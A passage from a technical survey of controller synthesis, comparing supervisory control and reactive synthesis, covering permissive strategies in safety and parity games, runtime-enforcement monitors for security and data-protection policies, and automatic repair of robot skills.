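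A supervisor that disables both starts forever is still non-blocking. The line begins in its marked state and stays there, and the definition treats that state as a completed task. Only the requirement that the supervisor be least restrictive excludes it.

### Why there is a single least restrictive supervisor

That demand is unambiguous for safety and non-blockingness. The union of two controllable sets is controllable, so two supervisors cannot each permit something that the other has to forbid.

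Ehlers and colleagues model a coffee machine as a plant that can grind and brew in any order between the button press and pouring. Two recipes are acceptable: grind once and brew twice, or grind twice and brew three times. One supervisor might permit only the weaker coffee and another only the stronger, and both would be correct. The union of the two supervisors permits both recipes. After one grinding step, it enables both grinding and brewing, and the plant's next event determines the recipe.

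For the general proof, let K₁ and K₂ be controllable sets of safe, completed histories, and take any history s that their union permits. Then s is the beginning of a history in K₁ or K₂, say K₁. If the plant can continue s with an uncontrollable event u, then K₁ permits su because it is controllable, so the union permits it too. K₁ also contains a way to complete s, so the union does too. Every complete history in the union is safe because it comes from K₁ or K₂. The same argument works for infinitely many sets, so the union of all controllable sets of safe, completed histories is itself controllable, and it contains all the others. Control theorists call it the supremal controllable sublanguage, and the supervisor that enforces it is the least restrictive one.

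The union must combine the histories that the supervisors allow, not their rules. The supervisor for the weaker coffee never lets the machine grind twice, so its rule for what may follow two grinding steps is arbitrary, and the union must ignore it.

Other requirements lack this property. Suppose a designer would accept either a system in which event a never occurs or one in which event b never occurs. Each alternative has its own least restrictive solution, but their union contains both events and satisfies neither. *Maximally Permissive Controlled System Synthesis for Modal Logic* (van Hulst, Reniers and Fokkink, 2014) defines a logic in which every requirement that has a solution has a unique most permissive one. To ensure this, the logic restricts "or" so that one side may only test the current state. It can still require that something hold in every reachable state, that a marked state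 remain reachable, or that the system never get stuck.

Their method also handles plants in which the same event can have different results. In their example, refilling a printer's ink may or may not turn an indicator light green, but it is required to do so every time. A supervisor that disables events would have to forbid refilling altogether in some states. Their method removes only the transition on which a refill leaves the light unchanged, though the result can no longer be separated into a plant and a supervisor. They used the proof assistant Coq to check that the construction is correct.

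### The algorithm

The algorithm for the least restrictive supervisor resembles the one for safety games, with an additional test for blocking:

1. Combine the plant and the specification into one automaton, and delete the states that violate the specification.
2. Delete every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted state. Repeat until no such state is left.
3. Delete every state from which no path through the remaining states reaches a marked state.
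4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither deletes anything.

The supervisor disables exactly the controllable events that lead from a remaining state to a deleted one. If the algorithm deletes the initial state, no correct supervisor exists. In the production line, step 2 deletes the two states in which machine 1 is working and the buffer is full. Step 3 deletes nothing, because the line can return to its idle state from each of the other six.

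The steps have to alternate because enforcing one property may break the other, as Ramezani, Krook and colleagues (2019) note in *Comparative Case Studies of Reactive Synthesis and Supervisory Control*. In a small example from Ehlers and colleagues, the steps end up deleting every state. A plant can generate an uncontrollable event u, then a controllable event c, then u again. The task is complete after uc, and the last u is forbidden. Step 2 deletes the state after uc, because the forbidden u could follow. Now neither the initial state nor the state after the first u has a path to a completed task, so step 3 deletes both. No supervisor can work here, because enabling c makes the forbidden u possible and disabling c leaves the task unfinished.

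Ehlers and colleagues also prove that the least restrictive supervisor, like the maximally permissive strategy of a safety game, needs no memory beyond the current state of the combined automaton.

### The two traditions side by side

| | Supervisory control | Reactive synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Input | automata for the plant and the specification, with a list of controllable events | a temporal-logic formula over input and output signals |
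| Runs | usually finite, with marked states for completed tasks | infinite |
| Who acts | the plant generates events and the supervisor disables some | the controller sets its outputs at every step |
| Progress | must always remain possible | must happen |
| Result | the least restrictive supervisor | any one correct controller |

Most of the difference in permissiveness comes from the row on progress. To connect the two problems, Ehlers and colleagues rewrite supervisory control as a game. They first build the specification into the plant. In each state, the controller then selects which controllable events to enable, and the environment carries out one of these or an uncontrollable event. The controller's goal is

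AG EF marked,

a formula of the branching-time logic CTL. A means "on every run from here" and E means "on some run from here", so the formula requires that a marked state be reachable from every state the system can get into. LTL, which describes one run at a time, has no counterpart to E. Ehlers and colleagues show that a requirement of this form has a unique maximally permissive strategy whenever it has any strategy. But if the goal is that every run actually reach a marked state, a best strategy may not exist, and this is one reason why reactive synthesis does not ask for it.

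Ramezani and colleagues, at Chalmers University of Technology, compared the traditions by modelling two problems in TuLiP, a reactive-synthesis tool, and in Supremica, a supervisory-control tool. One was a two-player game that starts with seven sticks. Players take turns removing one to three sticks, and whoever removes the last one loses. The first player has exactly one winning strategy, which begins by removing two sticks. Both tools found it, and permissiveness made no difference because there was no other winning strategy to allow.

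The other problem involved a self-driving car that shares a circular two-lane road with a human-driven car. The self-driving car must stay more than two units away from the other car when they are in the same lane, and it must signal before changing lanes. Given only these rules, TuLiP produced a controller that never moves the car from its starting position. When Ramezani and colleagues added the liveness requirements that the car move again and again and keep returning to position 0, TuLiP produced a controller that drives the car and has exactly one response to each behaviour of the other car.

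In Supremica, they marked position 0 instead. The resulting supervisor often allows the car several actions, but it also allows the car to drive one step and then stand still forever, as long as it could still return to position 0. They warn that in other models a supervisor might permit no movement at all, and that Supremica would not necessarily report this, because movement is not required. TuLiP does report an error if its liveness requirements cannot be met. As with any maximally permissive strategy, whoever chooses among the enabled actions must ensure progress.

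Neither tool's output was easy to check. Ramezani and colleagues found the result hard to interpret fully, even with a single lane of five cells.

### Processes that never terminate

From 1989 onwards, Ramadge, John Thistle and Wonham extended supervisory control to infinite runs. Both the plant and the specification can now include liveness, and the supervisor must guarantee its goal on every infinite run that the plant can complete. Schmuck, Moor and Majumdar compare this version with reactive synthesis in *On the relation between reactive synthesis and supervisory control of non-terminating processes* (2019) and find that a least restrictive supervisor is no longer guaranteed to exist.

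The proof for finite histories fails here because the union of correct supervisors need not be correct. One supervisor might let the plant postpone a job for at most ten steps, another for at most a hundred, and so on without end. Each is correct, but their union permits every finite postponement, and a supervisor that always allows one more step of delay cannot prevent the plant from postponing the job forever. A least restrictive supervisor still exists if the plant's own liveness excludes such runs, but in general the union is only an upper bound on what supervisors can achieve. Schmuck, Moor and Majumdar (2017) describe this bound as tight in an earlier, longer report of the same name.

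An algorithm for infinite runs can therefore only find some correct supervisor, which may be needlessly strict. The standard algorithm enables a controllable event only if the event brings the plant closer to its goal, except just after the plant has reached the goal. Schmuck and colleagues give an example in which the algorithm disables an event that leads the plant round a loop, even though the plant is assumed always to leave the loop eventually. Thistle and Wonham offered a partial remedy in 1994. The designer can specify a set of runs, and if the set meets certain conditions, the algorithm finds a correct supervisor that permits at least those runs.

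Schmuck and colleagues also show how to translate between reactive synthesis and supervisory control. To solve a reactive-synthesis problem with supervisory control, one treats the environment assumption as the plant, the guarantee as the specification, the inputs as uncontrollable events and the outputs as controllable ones. The supervisor may enable several outputs at once, so a final step selects one. To solve a supervisory-control problem with reactive synthesis, one treats the whole set of events the supervisor enables as the controller's output, and the event the plant then generates as its next input. This second translation works without further conditions only if the plant has no liveness assumptions. Otherwise, ordinary synthesis may return a supervisor that wins by preventing the plant from fulfilling those assumptions.

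Supervisory control excludes such victories by definition, because it requires non-conflictingness, the condition that Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck later imposed on their robot in the maze. In one example from Schmuck and colleagues, the controller repeatedly chooses between a branch where the assumption and the guarantee both hold and a branch where both fail. Ordinary synthesis chooses the second, and the supervisory-control algorithm chooses the first. A least restrictive supervisor happens to exist in this example. It enables both branches and relies on the plant to take the good one again and again, as assumed. This is reasonable only if the plant makes the choice, because a program that picks among the enabled events could choose the bad branch every time.

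### Building safe controllers piece by piece

Engineers usually describe a plant as a set of components that run in parallel, and the number of combined states can grow exponentially with the number of components. Researchers in supervisory control had long avoided building the full combination by synthesising supervisors for a few components at a time. Gagliardi, Braberman and Uchitel (2025), in *Scaling GR(1) Synthesis via a Compositional Framework for LTL Discrete Event Control*, extend this approach to liveness goals in GR(1), the efficient fragment of LTL from the last section. Since such goals have no most permissive controller in general, they split the work into many safety problems and one liveness problem:

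1. Choose a few components and combine them.
2. Weaken the goal so that it mentions only events of these components.
3. Compute a safe controller, which keeps the components in states from which the weakened goal is still achievable. For this step only, treat uncontrollable events that they share with other components as controllable, because the rest of the plant may prevent them.
4. Put the controlled components back into the plant as a single component. Wherever the safe controller relied on a shared event not happening, add a transition on that event to a dead end, so that later steps have to avoid it.
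5. Shrink the new component by merging states that differ only in events that no other component uses.
6. Repeat until one group contains everything that is left, and compute a controller for the full liveness goal on that group.

The final controller runs in parallel with all the safe controllers. The controllers in step 3 must be permissive, because a stricter controller for the first few components might rule out the only behaviour that works with the rest of the plant. Staying in winning states is a safety property, so a maximally permissive controller for it exists. The last step loses some of this permissiveness because it requires choosing one way to achieve the liveness goal.

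Merging states in step 5 can create a loop of uncontrollable events that the real plant could not follow forever, a problem that does not arise with finite runs. The method therefore keeps a list of these loops and assumes in later steps that the plant eventually leaves them.

Gagliardi and colleagues compared the method with ordinary synthesis on the full plant, running both in the tool MTSA. Five of their ten problem families came from *Compositional Supervisory Control via Reactive Synthesis and Automated Planning*, in which Ciolek, Braberman and colleagues used tools from neighbouring fields to find supervisors that need not be the least restrictive. The other five include a robot's search mission, a planning problem and the dining philosophers, a classic problem in concurrent programming.

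The compositional method solved more problems than ordinary synthesis in eight of the ten families. By the reported counts, it solved 269 of 530 problems, against 237 for ordinary synthesis. In four families, the largest problem it solved had at least a thousand times as many potential states as the largest that ordinary synthesis solved. Ordinary synthesis failed only when it ran out of memory, and doubling the memory increased the number of solved problems by less than 5%. The compositional method usually took longer, partly because shrinking the components is slow.

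It did worse on air-traffic control and on a factory transfer line. It solved 35 air-traffic problems, compared with 56 for ordinary synthesis. Gagliardi and colleagues blame the order in which it combined components, since their program took the first two on the list. In the air-traffic problems, these were monitors for different altitudes, which hardly interact, so combining them multiplied the states without ruling any out. Early trials with a better order looked promising.

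The advantage also depends on the synthesis tool. Gagliardi and colleagues estimated how the method would perform with two reactive-synthesis tools, Strix and Spectra, which represent sets of states symbolically instead of listing them. With each tool, the compositional and ordinary approaches solved the same number of problems. The ordinary approach took over 50% longer with Strix but was about 20% faster with Spectra.

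## Giving the controller more ways to intervene (from 2000)

How much a supervisor must forbid depends on which events it can control, as the production line in the last section showed. Computer security researchers found that the same is true of monitors, which watch a running program and intervene before it breaks a rule.

### Monitors that halt, drop, insert and edit

In 2000 Fred Schneider worked out what a monitor can enforce if its only intervention is to halt the program. Each time the program attempts an action, the monitor either allows it immediately or halts the program. One of his example policies forbids a program from sending anything after it has read a protected file. The monitor records whether the program has read the file, and halts the program the first time it tries to send something afterwards.

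Schneider showed that such monitors enforce exactly the safety properties. This follows from two requirements, which Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, call soundness and transparency. A monitor is sound if every run it outputs obeys the policy, and transparent if it leaves unchanged every run that already obeys the policy. A transparent monitor may therefore halt a program only when no continuation of the run can obey the policy. To be sound, it must also halt at some point in every run that violates the policy. So every violating run must have a finite prefix that no continuation can make obey the policy, which is the definition of a safety property.

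Transparency protects a program from a needlessly strict monitor. Khoury and Hallé show that without it, a monitor that may drop any action from any run, valid or not, could drop everything and so enforce every policy that allows a program to do nothing. They argue that a practical monitor should remove only the offending actions and keep the valid parts of the run.

From 2002 onwards, Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied monitors that can intervene in more ways. A suppression automaton can drop an action and let the program continue. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a server that must answer each request before it accepts another. A faulty version sometimes accepts a second request without answering the first. Schneider's monitor would shut this server down at the second request, whereas a suppression monitor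 drops further requests until the server has answered the first. A cruder monitor in the same paper drops every request on the ports it guards. This also enforces the rule, but an outside observer then sees the server's answers without the requests. The paper also gives an algorithm that turns any formula in the safety fragment of its logic into a correct suppression monitor.

If every run is possible, suppression adds no new policies to Schneider's class. A monitor that cannot put a dropped action back may drop it only when no valid continuation remains, which leads to safety properties again. The gain is that the program keeps running. (A monitor that knows from an analysis of the program that some runs cannot occur may be able to enforce more.)

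An insertion automaton can add actions to a program's run. For example, a policy may require a program to close every file it opens. A run that ends with an open file is invalid, but one further action would repair it, so the policy is not a safety property and no halting monitor can enforce it. An insertion monitor can, by adding the missing "close" before the program ends. It can also enforce some safety properties without blocking anything. If a program may write only to open files, the monitor can insert "open" before a write to a closed one.

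When a monitor can insert actions also matters. Khoury and Hallé consider a policy that forbids action *a* twice in a row, and a monitor that can insert actions only after the program has acted. This monitor can't intervene between two consecutive *a*'s once the second has occurred, so it must insert a different action after every *a*, even when the program was not going to repeat it. This enforces a stricter policy than the original. A monitor that can also insert before an action can wait until the program attempts a second *a* and insert a different action first.

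An edit automaton can both suppress and insert actions, so it can hold actions back and output them later. Suppose a program that acquires a resource must eventually release it. The monitor withholds the acquisition and everything after it until the program releases the resource, then outputs the whole block. If the program never releases the resource, the acquisition never takes effect. This method works for what Ligatti and his colleagues call renewal properties. For these properties, every valid infinite run has infinitely many valid prefixes, so the monitor eventually outputs everything in it. Every invalid infinite run has only finitely many, so the monitor at some point stops outputting anything. Renewal properties include all safety properties, some liveness properties and some that are neither.

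Replacing an action amounts to dropping it and inserting another. The shields for learning systems that appeared from 2015 often intervene in this way.

### Actions that a monitor cannot control

An edit automaton can hold actions back only if the outside world can wait for them. Ligatti and his colleagues pointed out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide that the email should never have gone out. Khoury and Hallé therefore sort actions by what the monitor can do with them:

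| Class | Can the monitor block it? | Can the monitor insert it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | yes | yes | opening a file |
| Suppressible | yes | no | sending an email |
| Insertable | no | yes | a delay before a request |
| Observable | no | no | an internal computation |

In Schneider's model every action is suppressible, and in Ligatti's every action is controllable. When a model mixes the two kinds, the monitor can enforce the policy about acquiring and releasing a resource only if every action that can occur in between is controllable. For example, it cannot enforce the policy if the program may send an email while holding the resource, because it cannot hold the email back and send it later.

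Khoury and Hallé prove that an enforceable policy stays enforceable when an action is moved to a more powerful class. A monitor that can only observe can enforce only the policy that allows every run.

Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, apply a similar classification to the European Union's data-protection law. They call an event causable if the monitor can bring it about and suppressable if the monitor can prevent it. Deleting a person's data is causable if the software gives the monitor a command to do it. Using the data is suppressable if the software always asks the monitor for permission first. A user's consent is only observable, because no monitor can give it on the user's behalf.

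One of their policies requires consent before any use of personal data. A monitor can enforce it by blocking only the uses that lack earlier consent. Hublet and colleagues call a policy transparently enforceable if some monitor can ensure compliance while intervening only where the policy would otherwise be violated. They also formalised Article 7(1), under which an organisation that relies on consent must be able to demonstrate it. Using their tool, WhyEnf, they confirmed that this provision is transparently enforceable if the monitor can block data processing. Other policies are enforceable but not transparently enforceable, so any monitor for them will sometimes intervene unnecessarily.

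If WhyEnf rejects a policy, Hublet and colleagues advise designers to extend the monitor's capabilities first, and to rewrite the policy or its vocabulary only if that fails. This order changes the specification as little as possible. But the real system must support those capabilities. For example, even if data use is declared suppressable, the monitor can't block it in a part of the software that never requests permission.

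### Supervisors that can force events

In 1994, Bertil Brandin and W. Murray Wonham published a timed version of supervisory control theory in which each clock tick is an event and the designer can mark certain other events as forcible. The supervisor can make a forcible event happen before the next tick, which gives supervisory control a counterpart to insertion.

In the production line, suppose "start 2" is forcible and machine 1 needs at least one tick to finish a part. If the buffer is full and both machines are idle, the supervisor may now let machine 1 start and then force machine 2 to take the waiting part before the next tick, so the buffer is empty by the time machine 1 can finish. If machine 2 is still busy with an earlier part, it cannot take another, and machine 1 must wait as before. This supervisor has to disable "start 1" in only one state, instead of two as in the last section.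 However, the buffer is now safe only if machine 2 starts on command, so the designer should not mark "start 2" as forcible if machine 2 may jam.

### A new action for the tank

The water tank of the first section had no controller for safe levels 1 and 2. The half-open valve setting, called "slow" here, makes one possible:

| Level | Open leads to | Closed leads to | Slow leads to | Harmless if 1–2 is safe | Harmless if 1–3 is safe |
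|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or 3 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 | slow | open, slow |
| 2 | 3 or 4 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | closed | closed, slow |
| 3 | 4 or 5 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 | (unsafe) | closed |

The new controller for levels 1 and 2 has no choice at either. For levels 1 to 3, the last column lists the five harmless pairs counted in the first section.

More generally, adding an action never shrinks the winning region of a safety game, as long as the controller can ignore it and the old actions keep their effects. To prove this, let Wₖ be the sets that the deletion algorithm computes with the old actions, and W′ₖ the sets it computes with the new action added. Both computations start from the safe states, so W₀ = W′₀. Now suppose that Wₖ ⊆ W′ₖ, and take any state s in Wₖ₊₁. Then s lies in Wₖ, and some old action a satisfies T(s, a) ⊆ Wₖ. So s also lies in W′ₖ, and T(s, a) ⊆ W′ₖ. Since a is still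 available, s belongs to W′ₖ₊₁. By induction, Wₖ ⊆ W′ₖ for every k, so W ⊆ W′ for the final sets.

If T(s, a) ⊆ W, then T(s, a) ⊆ W′, so the new maximally permissive strategy still allows everything that the old one allowed, including the harmless pairs.

Both conditions are necessary. The sticking valve changed the effect of an old action, which left the controller with no choices. If the tank's users could switch the valve to "slow" themselves, they could raise the water from level 2 to level 3, and the controller would again be unable to guarantee the safe range of 1 to 2.

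For specifications with liveness, the winning region cannot shrink either, because the controller can ignore the new action and use any strategy that won before. But the new action may give the controller another way to make an assumption false. With a key, the storeroom robot of the second section can lock the helper out and satisfy its specification without moving any crates. A designer who adds actions to such a specification should therefore add a condition like non-conflictingness, which ensures that the assumption can still be fulfilled.

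### Finding the skill that a robot lacks

A robot may have dozens of skills, such as moving a block from one place to another, so it is much harder to see which one is missing than to guess which valve setting the tank needs. In *Automatic Encoding and Repair of Reactive High-Level Tasks with Learned Abstract Representations*, Pacheck, James and colleagues (2021) compute suggestions for the missing skills. They describe each skill by the states in which the robot can use it and its possible outcomes, from which the environment picks. Their method looks for new or modified skills and leaves the task unchanged, whereas other repair methods usually restrict the environment or relax the task.

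In one experiment, a Baxter robot moves blocks on a table. The green block belongs at location F when a switch is on and at location C when the switch is off. The robot can move the block from C to F only by way of B. If a new rule forbids putting the block at B, for instance because of an obstacle, the task becomes unrealizable.

Pacheck and colleagues tested two repair methods. The first, enumeration, starts from a counterstrategy, a plan by which the environment defeats the robot, and finds the skills that lead the robot into a dead end, here the move from C to B. It then generates candidate skills with the same starting points but different outcomes, adds them to the specification, and runs synthesis again. For the green block, the method tried 62 candidates in 2.7 minutes, and six made the task realizable, including the obvious solution, a direct move from C to F.

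The second method changes the game while solving it. It starts with the states from which the robot can already reach its current goal, and enlarges this set by altering skills. It may remove an outcome that leads out of the set, or allow a skill to start from more states. It also gives the robot some blank skills, which can start and end anywhere until the method narrows them down. When the robot can win from the initial state, the method extracts a strategy and identifies the new or altered skills it uses.

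| Robot and obstacle to its task | Enumeration | Repair during synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Baxter, green block must avoid B | 6 suggestions in 163 s | 50 in 70 s |
| Baxter, move from C to B forbidden | 3 in 172 s | 36 in 47 s |
| Baxter, move from C to B missing | 68 in 6,420 s | 32 in 49 s |
| Baxter with plates, extra requirement | 9 in 1,214 s | 1 in 1.1 s |
| Kinova arm with vials, some arrangements forbidden | 22 in 25,167 s (unfinished) | 25 in 381 s |

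Enumeration took much longer in the third case because the counterstrategy contained no dead ends, so the method had to try new outcomes from the starting conditions of every skill. The plates and the vials each needed two new skills at once, and even 62 candidates form 1,891 pairs. With the vials, Pacheck and colleagues stopped the search after seven hours.

Enumeration produces skills that resemble the existing ones, while the faster method, repair during synthesis, may propose several unfamiliar skills together, which are harder to interpret. Both methods suggested actions that no robot can perform, such as leaving a block hovering above the table, because the specification did not rule them out. A 2020 version of the faster method could also propose skills that control what a user asks for, which is the robot's equivalent of making an assumption false. Pacheck and colleagues now forbid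 such changes, so the method finds no repair for some tasks.

### Checking that the robot can perform it

Pacheck and Kress-Gazit (2022), in *Physically-Feasible Repair of Reactive, Linear Temporal Logic-based, High-Level Tasks*, address the impossible suggestions. They also describe what happens during a skill as well as before and after it. A robot that carries a drink from one side of a table to the other may start and finish in safe positions and still pass over a laptop on the way. Their procedure runs in a loop:

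1. Symbolic repair proposes a change to an existing skill, such as a different route.
2. A neural network generates new movements that follow the proposal and stay as close as possible to the original ones. At least 90% of a sample must satisfy the new description.
3. A further test checks whether the robot can carry out the movements. For an arm, suitable joint angles must exist for every point on the path, and the arm must not collide with the robot's own body.
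4. If either test fails, the program forbids the steps that failed and returns to symbolic repair.

In one demonstration, a Baxter robot had to keep moving a block from side to side without passing over a phone in the middle of the table. The program first proposed moving the block behind the phone. The block could follow that path, but the arm would have hit the robot's torso. The program ruled out those steps and proposed a path in front of the phone, which the robot carried out.

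The other demonstration used a Jackal, a small wheeled robot. It had to visit square E or square F depending on a person's input, but the skill that took it there could end anywhere in a larger region containing both. The repair produced two versions of this skill, one that always ends in E and one that always ends in F. Like the tank's slow setting, these gave finer control over where the robot ended up. The procedure keeps all the original skills, so the robot loses no options.

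However, the 90% threshold weakens the guarantee. Once a new skill passes, synthesis treats it as always behaving as described, even though up to 10% of the sampled movements may not have.

### Recovery while the robot is working

A robot may also need a new skill in the middle of a task because something happens that its specification assumed would not. The synthesised strategy then no longer guarantees anything. In an earlier method, the robot stops and the user has to supply a new assumption, for example that an obstacle will repeatedly move out of the way, and the robot then waits for that to happen. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) instead lets the robot look for another way to complete the task.

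At every step, a monitor checks the safety assumptions against the previous state, the robot's action and the new state. If an assumption G ψ fails, the program interrupts the current skill and replaces the assumption with G(ψ ∨ o), where o describes the step that just occurred. It then runs synthesis again from the current state. If the weaker assumption makes the task unrealizable, the program searches for new skills, and a motion planner tries to implement them. If the program finds none, the robot stops and informs the user.

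Meng and Kress-Gazit tested this on a Stretch, a mobile robot with one arm, which carried a cup between a loading table and an assembly table. To reach the full cup, it had to move a tall block to another table. While it was picking up the block, someone put a stone on the spot where the block was meant to go. The program took 0.4 seconds to relax the assumption that the stone never moves, 16 seconds to find a skill for placing the block where the stone had been, and 1.1 seconds to compute a new strategy.

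Later, the cup became empty while the robot was halfway to the assembly area, which it was not allowed to enter with an empty cup. None of its skills started from that position. After 10.7 seconds the program proposed two new moves that together took the robot back to the loading area. The search is partly random, and in this run it did not find the smallest possible repair.

These times are short enough for a robot that can safely stand still, but not for one that has to react within a second. The relaxed assumption also allows only the step that the monitor observed, so the next unexpected event may require another repair. If the unexpected event is itself a collision, a new skill comes too late to prevent it.

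Each added skill needs its own output variable, which enlarges the game. Meng and Kress-Gazit therefore remove the suggested skills one at a time and restore a skill only if the task is unrealizable without it.

### Protecting the component that intervenes

A monitor that can issue commands is also a more attractive target for an attacker. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu, 2021) discusses this for the small industrial computers that operate pumps and valves. The Stuxnet worm reprogrammed such computers at an Iranian nuclear facility. The paper's design puts an edit automaton between each computer and the plant. The automaton lets correct commands through, suppresses incorrect ones and inserts missing ones, so the plant can keep operating even if malware has taken over the computer.

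Lanotte and colleagues address the objection that this only moves the problem from the computer to the monitor. They reply that the monitor does much less than the computer. It runs on separate hardware without an Internet or USB connection, and it enforces a fixed property that depends on the physics of the plant. Engineers can upgrade the computer's software without changing the monitor, and nobody can reconfigure the monitor while it runs. In their tests, they simulated a water-treatment plant, ran the control programs on Raspberry Pi computers and the monitors on separate programmable chips, and infected the control programs with five kinds of malware.

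The design assumes that the sensors and their connections deliver genuine readings. A false reading could make any monitor block a command the plant needs, but it could also make a monitor that can insert commands open the wrong valve by itself.

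## Why a most permissive strategy can fail to exist (from 2002)

In a safety game, the most permissive strategy allows exactly the moves that stay in the winning region, and it includes every other winning strategy. If the specification also requires progress, a most permissive strategy may not exist.

At each step, the controller of a ferry at a pier can wait or go, and the only requirement is F go, which means the ferry must eventually leave. The environment plays no part. "Wait at most *n* times, then go" is a winning strategy for every *n*. But a strategy that included all of these would also allow the ferry to wait forever, just as the union of supervisors with ever longer postponements let the plant postpone its job forever.

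A winning strategy must therefore forbid waiting after some number *n* of waits. But the strategy "wait at most *n* + 1 times" also wins, and it allows a run that the first strategy forbids. So no winning strategy allows every run that the other winning strategies allow.

Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002), in *Permissive strategies*, proved that no most permissive strategy exists in any parity game that is not essentially a safety game. Suppose some run stays in the winning region forever and still loses, as the endless wait does. For any finite beginning *u* of that run, the controller can follow *u* for as long as the environment does, then switch to a winning strategy. It still wins, because the winner of a parity game depends only on the numbers that recur forever. A most permissive strategy would have to include all these strategies, so it would allow every finite beginning of the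 losing run. It would then allow the whole run, because a strategy can forbid a run only by forbidding one of its moves. A most permissive strategy can therefore exist only if every run that stays in the winning region wins.

Some specifications that contain F pass this test. If the pier closes after three steps and traps any ferry still there, F go amounts to "go before the pier closes", which is a safety property. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015) cites a 2011 result by Ehlers and Finkbeiner that most permissive strategies exist for exactly those properties that reduce to safety once one takes the interaction with the environment into account. Checking whether a specification reduces to safety in this way can take doubly exponential time.

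### From a parity game to a safety game

Bernet and colleagues settled for a weaker goal. They call a winning strategy permissive if it includes all the runs of every memoryless winning strategy. A memoryless strategy allows the same moves each time the run returns to the same state. They wanted this freedom so that the controller could make another move if a temporary fault blocked one, instead of waiting for the repair. They also wanted it because a permissive strategy is more likely to contain behaviour that meets a requirement engineers add later.

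Every parity game has a permissive strategy in this sense. The construction adds counters that stop odd priorities (the numbers on the states, of which the smallest to recur forever must be even) from recurring too often:

1. For each odd priority *p*, count the states that carry it. This number, n_p, is the limit of a counter for *p*.
2. When the run passes through a state with odd priority *p*, add 1 to the counter for *p* and reset the counters for larger priorities. If the counter for *p* is already full, carry the 1 to the counter for the next smaller odd priority, as on an odometer. If no counter can take it, the counters overflow.
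3. When the run passes through a state with an even priority, reset the counters for all larger priorities.
4. Treat overflow as unsafe, and solve the resulting safety game by deletion.

A run that never overflows satisfies the original condition. If the smallest recurring priority were odd, then from some point on nothing would reset its counter, and the counters would eventually overflow.

The strategy also includes every memoryless winning strategy. The counters can overflow only after the run makes more than n_p visits to states of some odd priority *p* without passing through a smaller priority. Since only n_p states have priority *p*, the run has visited one of them twice. A memoryless strategy that allows this loop once allows it forever, so it cannot be winning.

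In the ferry game, the pier has priority 1 and the state after departure has priority 0. Only one state has priority 1, so the counter's limit is 1. The table compares this limit with a limit of 3.

| Counter on reaching the pier | Counter after the next step | Allowed with limit 1 | Allowed with limit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | go | wait, go |
| 1 | 2 | (losing) | wait, go |
| 2 | 3 | – | go |
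| 3 | 4 | – | (losing) |

With limit 1, the ferry must go at once. If it waited, its next step would overflow the counter, whether it waited again or went. The construction therefore permits nothing beyond "go at once", the only memoryless winning strategy. A higher limit also gives a winning strategy, and a limit of *N* allows *N* − 1 waits. In effect, the counter replaces "eventually" with a deadline that the designer has to choose.

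The method helps more in a game from the same paper, retold here with a robot and three rooms. From room A the robot can go to B or C, from C only to B, and from B it can return to A or stay. It must visit C only finitely often. One memoryless strategy never enters C, and another allows the robot to enter C but never to return from B to A. No memoryless winning strategy allows everything these two allow, because the robot could then circle through A, C and B forever. For a robot that starts in A, the counter strategy allows one visit to C and free movement between A and B before and after it, which includes everything that either memoryless strategy allows.

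The safety game can be exponentially larger than the parity game, since each state appears once for every setting of the counters. But if the controller can win from one setting, it can also win from any lower one, so it is enough to store the highest winning setting for each state. With *n* states and *d* priorities, this takes O(n^(d/2+1)) time and O(nd log n) space. Computing a permissive strategy therefore had the same worst-case bound as the best known in 2002 for finding the winning region alone.

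According to Anand and colleagues, Neider and others later extended the idea to strategies that go round a losing loop at most twice. Anand and colleagues object that such strategies typically allow too little behaviour to satisfy requirements added afterwards, and they use rules such as live groups instead.

### Penalties for blocked moves

We can rank two strategies numerically even when neither includes the other. In *Measuring Permissivity in Finite Games*, Bouyer, Duflot and colleagues (2009) study games in which the controller must reach a goal and incurs a penalty for each move it blocks. They call a strategy that may allow several moves a multi-strategy. Its penalty is the largest total weight of the moves it blocks along any run it allows.

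In their example, the controller starts in a state with moves to *b*, *c* and *d*. Blocking *b* carries a penalty of 5, and blocking *c* a penalty of 1. Winning from *b* adds a further penalty of 6, while winning from *d* adds only 2. If the controller allows only *d*, its total penalty is 5 + 1 + 2 = 8. If it allows both *b* and *d*, its worst-case total is 1 + 6 = 7, so it does better to allow *b*, even though winning from there adds the larger penalty.

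Bouyer and colleagues proved that, for summed penalties, an optimal multi-strategy always exists and needs no memory, and that an algorithm can find it in polynomial time. A state with *m* moves has 2^m − 1 non-empty sets of moves, but the algorithm doesn't have to check them all. If the controller allows some move, it may as well allow every move that leads to a lower later penalty, because this blocks less without making the worst case worse. So after sorting the moves by the penalty that follows them, the algorithm has only *m* sets to compare.

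The ferry also has an optimal strategy, but only because the penalty does not depend on how long the ferry can wait. If blocking "wait" has a penalty of 1, then "wait at most *n* times" has a penalty of 1 for every *n*, since it blocks waiting only once, so "go at once" is already optimal.

The same paper considers discounted penalties, where the penalty for blocking a move after *n* steps is λⁿ times the move's weight, for some λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9, the penalty for forbidding the ferry to wait is 1 at the start, 0.35 after ten waits and 0.005 after fifty. The designer can bring the penalty as close to 0 as they like but never to 0 itself, so there is again no optimum. The controller can get close to the best value in such games by following one memoryless multi-strategy for a long time and then switching to another that reaches the goal.

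Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games*, extended penalties to parity games by using the long-run average penalty per step. By this measure a most permissive multi-strategy always exists, though it may need infinite memory. Suppose the ferry must cross repeatedly and takes one step to return. If it may wait up to *k* times before each crossing, the controller blocks waiting at most once every *k* + 2 steps, so the average penalty is 1/(*k* + 2). If the limit rises by one with every crossing, the average tends to 0, which is optimal. The most permissive controller by this measure therefore lets the ferry's delays grow without bound.

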